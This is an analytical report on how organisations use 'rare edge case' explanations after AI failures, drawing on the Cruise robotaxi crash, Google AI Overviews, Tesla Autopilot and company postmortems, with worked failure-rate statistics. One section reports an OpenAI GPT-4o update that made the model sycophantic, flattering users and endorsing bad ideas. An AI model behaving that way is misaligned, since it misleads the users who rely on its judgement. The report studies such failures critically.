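# Rarity and root cause in AI incident investigations

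## What does it mean to call an AI failure a rare edge case?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian or a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine. The organisation that built or ran the system then has to explain what happened. It often says the event was an edge case, an unusual and perhaps unprecedented situation that the system had never had to handle. This is sometimes correct, but it is hard to check because people use the phrase for several different claims, and because they can easily mistake a statement about how unusual an event was for an explanation of why it happened.

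### Who reviews an incident, and for what purpose

A post-incident review, which software engineers often call a postmortem, is a written account of what happened, why, and what ought to change. The company involved may write the review itself or hire an outside firm, as the robotaxi company Cruise did after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. A regulator can also open its own inquiry. In some industries, an independent board such as the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States does the work.

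Aviation has had international rules for accident investigations since 1951, when the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted its first standards. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2016), the eleventh edition of those standards, makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. Each state must set up an investigating authority independent of its aviation regulator and keep the investigation separate from any court proceedings. A company that reviews its own AI system has no such separation, so the engineers who must repair the system may be working from the same document as the lawyers who expect a claim for damages.

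The Human Diver's *What Is the Purpose of an Investigation in Diving?* (2026) summarises the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's view that people want four things from an investigation at once. They want to know what happened, how to stop it happening again, who crossed a line, and why anyone had to suffer. For a company, these are roughly explanation, prevention, liability and reassurance. The article compares reports on two collisions at sea. The first killed someone in good visibility, and the report concentrated on the crew's failure to keep a lookout and follow procedure. The second killed nobody and happened in fog in a narrow channel, and the investigators examined the waterway itself, even listing the removal of a lighthouse as an option. The article attributes this difference to the pressure that a death creates, but two cases cannot establish that, especially as a British board investigated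 one and a Danish board the other. Dekker argues more convincingly that the fact that explains one accident is often not the thing to change to prevent the next. For example, a diver's forgotten step may explain a death, but retraining divers does nothing about the time pressure that made forgetting likely.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the reporting frameworks of several public bodies and research groups and found no consensus on whether a report should contain enough information for a causal analysis or only flag events that deserve one. "It was an edge case" is adequate in a report that only flags events, but it leaves most of a causal analysis still to be done.

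### The vocabulary

An invented example can illustrate all the main terms. A company runs knee-high, wheeled robots that deliver groceries along the pavement. One evening, a robot drives off a kerb with a worn, rounded edge, tips into the road and causes a cyclist to fall and break a wrist.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did | The robot tips into the road and the cyclist breaks a wrist |
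| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | The robot tips into the road and the cyclist swerves past it |
| Hazard | A state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions | The robot's software misjudges the height of rounded kerbs |
| Precursor | An earlier event or warning that shares causes with the incident | Three weeks before, another robot hung with one wheel over a rounded kerb until a passer-by pulled it back |
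| Root cause | The underlying cause whose removal should prevent recurrence | The company opens new districts without checking that its training images cover their kerbs |
| Contributing factor | Something that made the incident more likely or its harm worse | Managers had raised the robots' top speed that month |
| Edge case | A situation at or beyond the limits of a system's design, training or testing | A rounded kerb, when every training image shows a square one |
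| Long tail | The many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common | Rounded kerbs, kerbs under wet leaves, kerbs half hidden by a skip, and hundreds more |

Several of these definitions are disputed. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, counts near misses as incidents. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an OECD paper, reserves the word for actual harm and classes near misses as hazards. The choice affects how rare a failure looks, since an organisation that records only harm has fewer earlier events to compare with the latest one. The wider definition is better for studying causes. ICAO notes that in aviation the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result", and the cyclist who swerved faced a robot with exactly the same fault.

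"Precursor" also has a narrow and a wide sense. The National Academies' *Understanding Accident Precursors*, from a workshop of American engineers, describes a precursor as a situation with some but not all of the ingredients of a worse one. The workshop's organisers asked participants to keep to events in the accident chain, but the National Academies' *A Note on Definitions* reports that some also included shifts in an organisation's culture. The robot with its wheel over the kerb is a precursor in either sense, while a decision to shrink the testing team is one only in the wider sense.

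Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses "underlying", "latent" and "root" causes almost interchangeably, and its *Human factors in accident investigations* describes finding them as the key to preventing similar accidents. *Annex 13* distinguishes causes, which led to the event, from contributing factors, whose absence would have made it less probable or less severe. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, wants to drop the first category, as it proposes in *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023).

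"Edge case" is the least consistently defined term of all. BSI's *Edge case* (British Standards Institution, 2022) applies it to a rare but plausible value of a single parameter, such as extremely poor visibility, and uses "corner case" for a combination of such values. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues surveyed the research on self-driving cars in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) and found no unified definition. They adopt one that covers novel or rare situations that need specific design attention, where "rare" situations still happen often enough across a full fleet to be a problem. Engineers who call something an edge case are therefore saying that it needs work.

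In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, however common it may be on the street. His team once tested an early perception system, the software a vehicle uses to detect objects, and found that it had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Road workers in yellow vests are a common sight, but the developers had apparently trained the system without rain or construction zones. Koopman adds that, equipment defects aside, a self-driving car that makes a mistake has by definition encountered an edge case. If he is right, a company that calls a failure an edge case has told the public only that the system had not learned to handle the situation, which was already fairly clear from the failure.

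He objects to a different use of the phrase, as a "deflection excuse" for an embarrassing news story. He rejects the excuse mainly because of the long tail, in which there are so many kinds of rare event that their combined risk is too large to ignore. He compares driving data to a record of a million lottery tickets, which would almost certainly contain no grand prize, even though that prize matters more than any other outcome. Severe crashes are missing from driving data in the same way.

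### Four claims in one phrase

Suppose the robot company announces that the fall was "an unprecedented edge case". A reader could take this to mean that such falls are infrequent, that this one was new, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that it is poor evidence of how the robots normally behave. Most readers probably take it to mean all four. But the claims are independent, and small changes to the story would make some of them true and others false.

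Suppose a company's delivery robots fall off rounded kerbs about once in 50,000 deliveries. The company has already recorded nineteen falls, its engineers predicted them before launch, and the fault lies in the depth estimate that every robot makes at every kerb. Such falls are infrequent, but another one would not be new or unforeseeable, and it would reveal a good deal about normal operation.

Suppose the city now starts replacing its kerbs with a sloping rubber type. On the first morning, a robot falls off one, which has never happened anywhere before. By the end of the week, robots are falling at every third rubber kerb. The city had published its plans a year earlier, and the software uses the same method to detect these kerbs as all others. So the first fall was new, but none of the other claims holds. Real traffic also includes things that are new but not rare. Rahmani and colleagues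 mention e-scooters, which could count as an edge case when they first arrived in cities.

A claim that a failure is new is also only as reliable as the records behind it. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. They also cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Few organisations can honestly claim more than that a failure is the first they know of.

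It is hard to construct an example of a failure that is unforeseeable but not rare in any other sense. Suppose the coating on a supplier's lenses ages in a way that no test known at the time would have revealed. For months the robots misjudge one kerb in fifty and bump down without damage, and their logs record each jolt as rough pavement. Then one of them hits the cyclist. The failure was frequent, had happened thousands of times before, and was part of the robots' daily behaviour, yet nobody had the means to predict it. Even here, a critic might ask why nobody investigated so many jolts. Common failures leave traces, so whether people could have foreseen one depends heavily on what they had chosen to examine.

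An event that an organisation did not foresee may still have been foreseeable. *The power and pain of words*, an article about how hospitals speak to patients after harm, warns that the phrase "unanticipated event" may lead a family to wonder why nobody anticipated it. The family's question is fair, because the phrase describes what the hospital expected and leaves open whether a more careful hospital would have foreseen the event.

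Finally, suppose a mechanic fits one robot with wheels from an older model, so that it topples at almost every kerb. The depot makes this mistake about once a week, and the service manual warns against it. The fall is common, well known and predictable, but it is much better evidence about the depot than about how a correctly assembled robot crosses a kerb. The claim therefore holds only if "the system" means the robots without the people who maintain them.

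Each claim needs its own evidence. A count of falls and deliveries will show whether falls are infrequent, and a search of the records helps show whether this one was new. To judge whether the fall was foreseeable, a reviewer has to find out what people knew and what they could have tested. The claim that the fall is poor evidence of normal behaviour is the hardest to support, because the reviewer must first establish why the robot fell.

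### Frequency and cause

The frequency of a failure is the number of times it happens divided by exposure, the amount of use over which it is counted, such as deliveries made, miles driven or questions answered. The cause of a failure is the reason it happened when it did. An investigator can know a failure's frequency without knowing anything about its cause.

Take two companies whose robots both fall once in 50,000 deliveries. Company A's robots come to a rounded kerb on only one delivery in 50,000, and they fall off it every time, because the software cannot recognise it. Company B's robots come to a rounded kerb on one delivery in fifty and fall at one in a thousand of them, when a worn motor happens to slip. In both cases the frequency of falls is the frequency of rounded kerbs multiplied by the chance of a fall at each:

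- Company A: 1/50,000 × 1 = 1/50,000
- Company B: 1/50 × 1/1,000 = 1/50,000

The two failure rates are identical, but Company A needs to retrain its software and Company B needs new motors. If both fleets moved to an old quarter where every delivery crosses one rounded kerb, Company A's robots would fall on every delivery, while Company B's would fall once in a thousand. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the original failure rates.

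How often failures happen, and when, can offer a clue to their cause, as when the robots' falls cluster on wet mornings. Somebody who must decide whether to keep the robots running also needs to know how often they fall and how severe the consequences could be. Perset and Aranda define risk as a function of both the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences, and Koopman argues that in life-critical systems risk matters more than frequency.

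Calling an AI failure a rare edge case becomes a problem when the rarity is offered in place of a cause. This report uses "rarity attribution", which is not an established term, for any explanation of a failure that rests on how unusual its circumstances were. A working paper for a 2008 meeting of ICAO defines a cause as an act, omission, condition or circumstance whose removal would have prevented the event or reduced the damage. The rounded kerb is a cause by this definition, because Company A's robot would have stayed upright without it. The kerb's rarity is not, because the robot would still have fallen if rounded kerbs were common and everything else were the same. The same paper observes that accidents need several enabling factors to come together. Almost any accident is therefore an improbable combination when described in full, even if its causes are easy to correct.

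The company can reasonably argue that rarity helped cause the failure. Rounded kerbs were rare in the city, so few of them appeared in the training images, and the software never learned to recognise them. But the relevant rarity is in the training images, and the company can change that by collecting more images of rounded kerbs. It could also have kept its robots off streets with kerbs that the images did not cover.

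## How have AI companies used rarity to explain failures?

In the best-documented example, the chief executive of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, called a crash involving one of its driverless taxis an edge case. The taxi hit a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet along the road. Outsiders can check the chief executive's description unusually well because Cruise published the findings of two firms it hired to investigate. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with the authorities, and the engineering firm Exponent carried out a root cause analysis. Koopman (2024) merged the evidence from both firms into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

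### The Cruise crash

In 2023 Cruise and its competitor Waymo were running hundreds of robotaxis in San Francisco. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) describes months of complaints about them, including dozens from emergency services about blocked roads. On 17 August a Cruise car failed to give way to a fire engine with its lights and siren on, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then limited how many cars Cruise could run. Many of these cars had nobody inside to take over. Contractors in Arizona could see a car's video and give it guidance, but only when its software sent a request for help.

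On the evening of the crash, an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light changed and both cars set off, a woman stepped onto the pedestrian crossing on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

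| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −10 | The light turns green while both cars are standing still |
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing; the robotaxi is moving at 5.5 mph |
| −7.7 | The robotaxi's software predicts that she will cross its lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; the car has reached 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
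| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without having braked |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses its track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it; the car is doing 18.4 mph |
| −0.41 | The software predicts an imminent collision |
| −0.25 | It sends commands to steer and brake; the car is doing 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
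| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car sets off again to pull out of traffic, with the woman underneath |
| 5.8 | The software detects a slipping wheel and begins a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest with a rear wheel on her legs |

The contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. It could have continued for 100 feet, but it stopped after 20 because the woman's body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

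### "Extremely rare event"

The next day, members of Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to take the fleet off the road. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided to keep it running. Vogt justified the decision by calling the crash an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case" and weighing it against the company's overall safety record, according to Quinn Emanuel's lawyers, whom Koopman quotes. The lawyers may have heard this secondhand, since a passage reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Report to GM Board of Directors on Cruise “Sev-0” Oct 2 Crash* puts "reportedly" before Vogt's description.

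Vogt used rarity to justify keeping Cruise's cars on the road, not to explain the crash. Frequency does matter to such a decision, but Cruise had not yet estimated how often the failure would recur. Its engineers spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations, and on 26 October they concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits in California. Cruise cited the estimate as one of its reasons for pausing its entire driverless fleet.

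Cruise published the estimate in a recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the crash as "this singular incident". It also reports that all 950 copies of the software had the defect and that a similar collision could happen again. The crash was therefore singular only in that it had happened once so far.

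The notice explains the dragging by a software error, not only by its rarity. After a collision, one part of the software determined whether the car pulled over or stayed where it was, based partly on which side of the car had been hit. It misclassified this collision as a side impact and made the car pull over. Cruise changed the software and wrote that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October.

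Cruise said much less about the first impact. The notice mentions only that the car "braked aggressively but still made contact". Cruise wrote in a later statement that its car "unavoidably struck her", as quoted in TipRanks' *GM's Cruise accepts Quinn Emanuel's conclusions on October 2 incident*.

### What Koopman found

The timeline makes "unavoidably" hard to defend. According to Exponent's calculations, the robotaxi would have missed the woman if it had started braking the moment she entered its lane. It sent the braking command about half a second later, and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. Koopman accepts that a real system may need time to react, but points out that even a slightly faster response would probably have reduced her injuries.

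The car also had less time than it needed because it had accelerated. During the 2.6 seconds that the woman was in its lane, it sped up by 8 mph because the software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down or take other care when they approach someone on a crossing. Koopman argues that the car may have broken this rule, as the Nissan did, and that it is risky to accelerate towards a pedestrian on the basis of a confident prediction about her.

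The software had tracked the woman for more than 35 seconds before it lost her. Almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the software was predicting paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it did not account for collisions between other road users, so it did not act on this prediction. After the Nissan hit her, the software recognised her only intermittently. It finally braked because something was occupying the road ahead, which its designers had programmed it to treat as a possible pedestrian. Koopman gives Cruise credit for that precaution.

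Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", in effect claiming that nobody could have foreseen it. Koopman answers that pedestrians being hit and thrown into other lanes is "quite foreseeable". He gives no figures for how often this happens, so this is an engineering judgement. But a designer only had to expect that crashes happen in neighbouring lanes and that people and vehicles do not move normally afterwards, not foresee this exact sequence.

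The decision to pull over was the most serious fault. The car set off again one twentieth of a second after stopping. Its software had requested help from the contractors but did not wait for an answer, even though a side camera showed the woman's legs throughout. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating. Koopman suspects that Cruise programmed its cars to clear the road quickly because the city had complained so much about blocked traffic. This is plausible, but the published reports do not explain the design.

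Exponent found no failed hardware or software, so the car behaved roughly as designed. Koopman calls this kind of shortcoming a functional insufficiency, meaning that a design works as intended but is not good enough for the situations it meets. The rarity of the crash therefore shows little about the car. Hit-and-run drivers must rarely throw pedestrians in front of robotaxis, but a car that speeds up towards people it expects to move will do so at ordinary crossings, and a car that drives off after a supposed side impact could do so after many different collisions.

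Quinn Emanuel's lawyers wrote that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan's driver, and Koopman agrees that this is "narrowly true". By the previous section's definition, the driver's behaviour was a cause of the crash, and the robotaxi's pullover was a further cause of the woman's injuries. Cruise could change only the pullover. Koopman's analysis is limited because he worked entirely from the two commissioned reports. Exponent's report is heavily redacted in places, and both firms excluded safety engineering from their scope.

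The public initially heard about only half of these events. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people for the report that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, and found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging, and left the dragging out of the crash reports it sent to NHTSA one day and ten days after the event. The lawyers concluded that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the first collision. Omitting the dragging made the crash look rarer than it was, because it left only a freak collision that somebody else had started. Vogt resigned, and Cruise cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

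Cruise continued to describe defects as rare, writing in a 2024 recall of 1,194 vehicles that another fault could arise "in rare circumstances". This wording is acceptable in a recall notice, which has to state both what a defect is and when it appears.

### Google's uncommon queries

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above search results for users across the United States. People soon shared screenshots of absurd answers, including one that recommended eating rocks for their minerals and another that suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) quotes a Google spokesperson, who replied that the examples were "generally very uncommon queries" and did not represent most people's experience. The reply contains two claims, one about how often people ask such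 questions and one about how the product normally behaves.

Google gave a fuller account in a blog post at the end of the month. The post said that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and that few websites discussed the question seriously. Search engineers call this kind of gap a data void. One of the few pages on the subject was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. The search system found the page, and the language model summarised it accurately but presented it as a serious answer.

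This explanation is better than the spokesperson's because it shows how an unusual question leads to a bad answer. If few people ask a question, few people write about it, and a joke can become the best match. But Google had decided to show a summary even when it had little to summarise, and its software could not recognise satire. Google could change both, and it reported more than a dozen technical improvements, including better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satire and forum material, and limits on when a summary appears.

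Rarity explains the pizza answer less well. Someone whose cheese keeps sliding off a pizza could reasonably ask what to do about it, and Google traced answers of this kind to sarcastic posts on discussion forums. The system had used a joke as advice, and forums contain jokes about common subjects too.

Google's description of its tests suggests another cause. Before the launch, it deliberately tried to provoke bad answers, evaluated the feature on "samples of typical user queries", and tested it on a share of real searches. A sample of typical queries will contain few unusual ones, so good results on it provide little assurance about how the feature handles unusual queries. Google indirectly acknowledged this when it wrote that nothing compares with having millions of people use a feature.

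In the same post, Google reported finding a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. This figure could mislead readers because it counts only answers that are potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules. It excludes answers that are merely wrong, so the true error rate could be far higher. On accuracy, Google wrote only that AI Overviews performed about as well as featured snippets, an older feature that displays extracts from web pages. Google gave no error rate for either.

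Uncommon queries also become more common once the news reports them. Roytburg describes how The Verge later asked Google how much glue to put on a pizza and received the same advice, this time citing a Business Insider article about the original mistake. The coverage had filled the data void with more text about glue. When Fortune's reporters tried similar searches, no AI Overview appeared, so Google may have blocked the feature for those searches by then.

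### Tesla's rare circumstances

Tesla had made a comparable claim eight years earlier. On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to supervise. A lorry crossed the road in front of him, and the car drove under its trailer without braking, killing him.

In the blog post *A Tragic Loss* (2016), Tesla wrote that neither Brown nor Autopilot had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. It said the car passed under the trailer because of the trailer's height, its position across the road and the "extremely rare circumstances" of the impact. Tesla therefore used rarity to explain why the crash was so severe. It attributed the lack of braking to the white trailer and the bright sky, neither of which is unusual in Florida.

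On 1 March 2019 a very similar crash happened at Delray Beach, also in Florida. Jeremy Banner switched on Autopilot in his Tesla Model 3 about ten seconds before a lorry crossed the road ahead. Neither he nor the car braked, the car went under the trailer at almost 70 mph, and Banner died. In *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with Banner's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It also cited Autopilot's design, which allowed drivers to stop paying attention, and Tesla's failure to restrict the system to the conditions it was designed for. Tesla had told investigators that the car's emergency braking was not designed to respond to crossing traffic.

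The board had identified much the same design problem after Brown's death. In 2017 it asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to limit such systems to suitable roads and to monitor drivers' attention more effectively. By early 2020 only Tesla had not replied. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger warnings and controls. In April 2024 NHTSA reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot appeared to have played a part.

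The second crash undermines any suggestion that the first was a one-off, although two such crashes in almost three years don't prove that this kind of crash is common, since Tesla's customers drove an enormous distance with Autopilot in that time. The two cars used different cameras and image-recognition software, so the white trailer and the bright sky were probably not the most useful things to investigate. The shared cause was that drivers could use Autopilot in places where lorries cross, without watching the road. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) lists Tesla crashes among the typical entries in the AI Incident Database and reports 41 in one category alone. That number is not a crash rate, because it includes many different kinds of crash and the database relies on news reports.

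### Reviews that named a process

Other companies have explained failures by describing how their own procedures failed to catch them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users found that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In its second review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

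OpenAI then explained why it had released the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable results. It called this the wrong decision and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative. Readers can dispute this diagnosis or check later whether OpenAI kept its promise, which they could not do if the explanation mentioned only unusual circumstances.

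Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) examined a period in August and September of that year when its Claude models intermittently gave worse answers. Anthropic found three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers that were set up for much longer texts.
- A misconfiguration occasionally inserted stray characters, such as Thai script in an English answer.
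- A hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for a chip, sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

Anthropic could have called the routing error rare, since it initially affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change to the way Anthropic distributed traffic then made the error much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of those requests. Anthropic said it took weeks to find the faults because its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which they occurred. It promised to run more sensitive tests, and to run them continuously on the live service.

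These two reviews show that an AI company can publish an explanation based on process, but the comparison with Cruise is not entirely fair. Sycophancy reached very many users at once, so OpenAI could hardly have called it an edge case. Cruise had to explain how its car had seriously injured a pedestrian while regulators were deciding whether to suspend its permits, and neither of the other companies was in that position. A better test would be a severe failure that happened once and could plausibly be blamed on bad luck.

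### How common are rarity explanations?

The Cruise, Google and Tesla cases cannot establish how often incident reviews attribute failures to rarity, because they are well known partly for the phrases the companies used to call the failures rare. Critics of AI companies sometimes assume that such explanations are common. Researchers have studied larger samples of companies' responses to AI failures, but to answer other questions.

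*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository. The researchers used a language model to classify what happened after each incident and checked a sample of the results by hand. The party responsible made a public statement in 541 cases, or 51 per cent. AI companies changed the design of a system in 109 cases and investigated the harm themselves in 72. The statements range from Air Canada's promise to update a chatbot that had misinformed a customer to Tesla's release of vehicle logs suggesting that a driver was at fault. But the study grouped denials, justifications and apologies together, so its figures do not show how many companies offered an excuse or which excuses they gave.

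Richards and colleagues studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose editors tag public responses. Only 48 incidents had a tagged response, and 97 per cent of the tagged reports did not meet the database's own definition of a response. The researchers found only five official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. Those companies promised to improve but did not explain what they had learned. When companies answered questions from journalists or regulators, they often blamed somebody else. For example, after a hospital found that an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, its developer pointed out that customers could adjust it. In this small sample, companies commonly blamed a user or a supplier, and rarity was not a recurring explanation.

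The largest study, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), collected 9,705 entries from three repositories and classified the responses in 6,893 of them. Depending on the repository, between 30.1 and 42.8 per cent of the classified entries mentioned an investigation, while only 3.3 to 4.4 per cent contained a denial or an avoidance of responsibility. These figures don't show that companies rarely make excuses, because the study counted a response as denial only if the company rejected responsibility, disputed the harm, refused to act or avoided responding. If a company blamed an edge case and then updated its software, the study would record the update. The study also used one news article per entry, generally the first one listed, and journalists often write that article long before a review is finished.

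*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with what companies disclose to American investors. Its coding rules exclude any sentence that would fit several incidents equally well, which would rule out many statements about edge cases. Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures to find out which communication strategies improve media coverage.

| Study | Sample | What the researchers measured | Closest result to a count of rarity explanations |
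|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 1,060 incidents | Actions taken after harm | 541 public statements of all kinds |
| Richards and colleagues | 962 incidents | Responses tagged in a database | Five voluntary official statements |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | 6,893 classified entries | 32 types of response | Denial or avoidance in 3.3 to 4.4 per cent |
| *Whose Risks Count?* | 1,901 incidents | Disclosure of risks to investors | None |
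| Prahl and Goh | 23 failures | Communication strategies and media coverage | None |

None of these studies reports how often companies explain a failure by its rarity, so they don't show that companies do this often. The best-known cases also suggest that the assumption is slightly misdirected. At both Cruise and Google, engineers identified faults and changed the software, while a chief executive defending a decision and a spokesperson answering the press talked about rarity. A researcher counting rarity explanations would therefore have to record both whether the company called each incident rare and whether it named a cause.

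## When is a claim of rarity correct?

Calling a failure an "edge case" implies four claims, and the claim that the failure is infrequent is the easiest to check. Anyone who knows the failure's rate and the exposure can do the calculation in one line. Finding a trustworthy rate is harder, because a company can make almost any failure look rare by choosing which events to count.

### Rate and exposure

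The expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the exposure. If failures happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is:

1 − e^(−expected number)

The constant e is about 2.718. The chance is almost equal to the expected number when that number is small, and is 95 per cent when it is 3.

Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in which its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian could happen again every 10 million to 100 million miles. GM Authority's *GM's Cruise Racks Up 4 Million Driverless Miles* (2023) reports that the company passed 3 million driverless miles in July 2023, reached 4 million soon afterwards, and was adding more than 1 million a month. Cruise had therefore driven roughly 5 million driverless miles when the crash happened on 2 October. For comparison, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

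| Exposure | At one per 100 million miles | At one per 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million miles (Cruise, October 2023) | 0.05 expected, 5% chance of at least one | 0.5 expected, 39% chance |
| 271.3 million miles (a fleet with Waymo's mileage) | 2.7 expected, 93% chance | 27 expected, over 99.9% chance |

Cruise was unlucky if the lower rate is right. At the higher rate, the crash was hardly surprising, even though the same car could have driven for several human lifetimes without another crash.

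A rare failure happens more often when a fleet drives more miles. Waymo has described driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, cars with Cruise's defect would have such a collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks, though nothing suggests that Waymo's cars have it. Cruise, at about 1 million miles a month, would have had one every ten months to eight years. The risk per mile would be the same in both fleets, but only Cruise could plausibly describe each collision as a one-off.

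### What a clean record shows

Before October 2023 Cruise had no record of such a dragging. Under the statisticians' rule of three, if no failures have occurred, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below three divided by the exposure. The rule works because a fleet expected to have three failures has only a 5 per cent chance of having none. Cruise's 5 million miles could therefore rule out only rates above about one per 1.7 million miles. A clean record of that length could not justify an estimate of one per 10 million, so Cruise had to use simulations and past driving data.

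Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in three of its cities. For each city, the table compares the rule-of-three upper bound on the crash rate with Waymo's estimate for human drivers on similar streets.

| City | Miles without a human driver | Upper limit on Waymo's rate, per million miles | Human drivers' rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
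| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's record in Los Angeles is good evidence that its cars cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers do. Its record in Atlanta is too short to show this. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have averaged 1.9 serious-injury crashes there, and would have had none about 15 per cent of the time. The Austin record is borderline. The counts of zero are also provisional, because Waymo marks a crash's severity as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

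### What one failure should change

A single crash does little to narrow the range of plausible crash rates. One crash in 5 million miles is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with any rate from one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million. A reviewer therefore has to combine the crash with what people had reason to believe beforehand, using Bayes' theorem.

Suppose a company's engineers calculate that a particular failure happens once per 100 million miles. Before any crash, a reviewer is 90 per cent sure that they are right. She gives a 10 per cent chance that they have missed something and the true rate is once per 2 million miles. She then learns that the fleet has had at least one such failure within 5 million miles.

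| | One per 100 million miles | One per 2 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Belief beforehand | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of at least one failure in 5 million miles | 4.9% | 91.8% |
| Belief multiplied by chance | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| Belief afterwards | 32% | 68% |

The last row is each product divided by the sum of the products, 13.6 per cent. After one failure, strong confidence in the engineers' figure has become a suspicion that it is wrong.

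The result depends on what she has learned. If she were certain that this was the only failure in 5 million miles, the answer would be almost the reverse, with 68 per cent for the lower rate and 32 per cent for the higher. At one failure per 2 million miles, the fleet should have had two or three by then, so the absence of others supports the engineers' lower rate. A search for earlier failures can therefore change the conclusion as much as the crash did, and a company that has not searched should not assume there were none.

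The reviewer's 10 per cent is an allowance for a mistaken risk estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that every very low probability needs such an allowance. When experts calculate the chance of a disaster, they really give the chance of disaster if their argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

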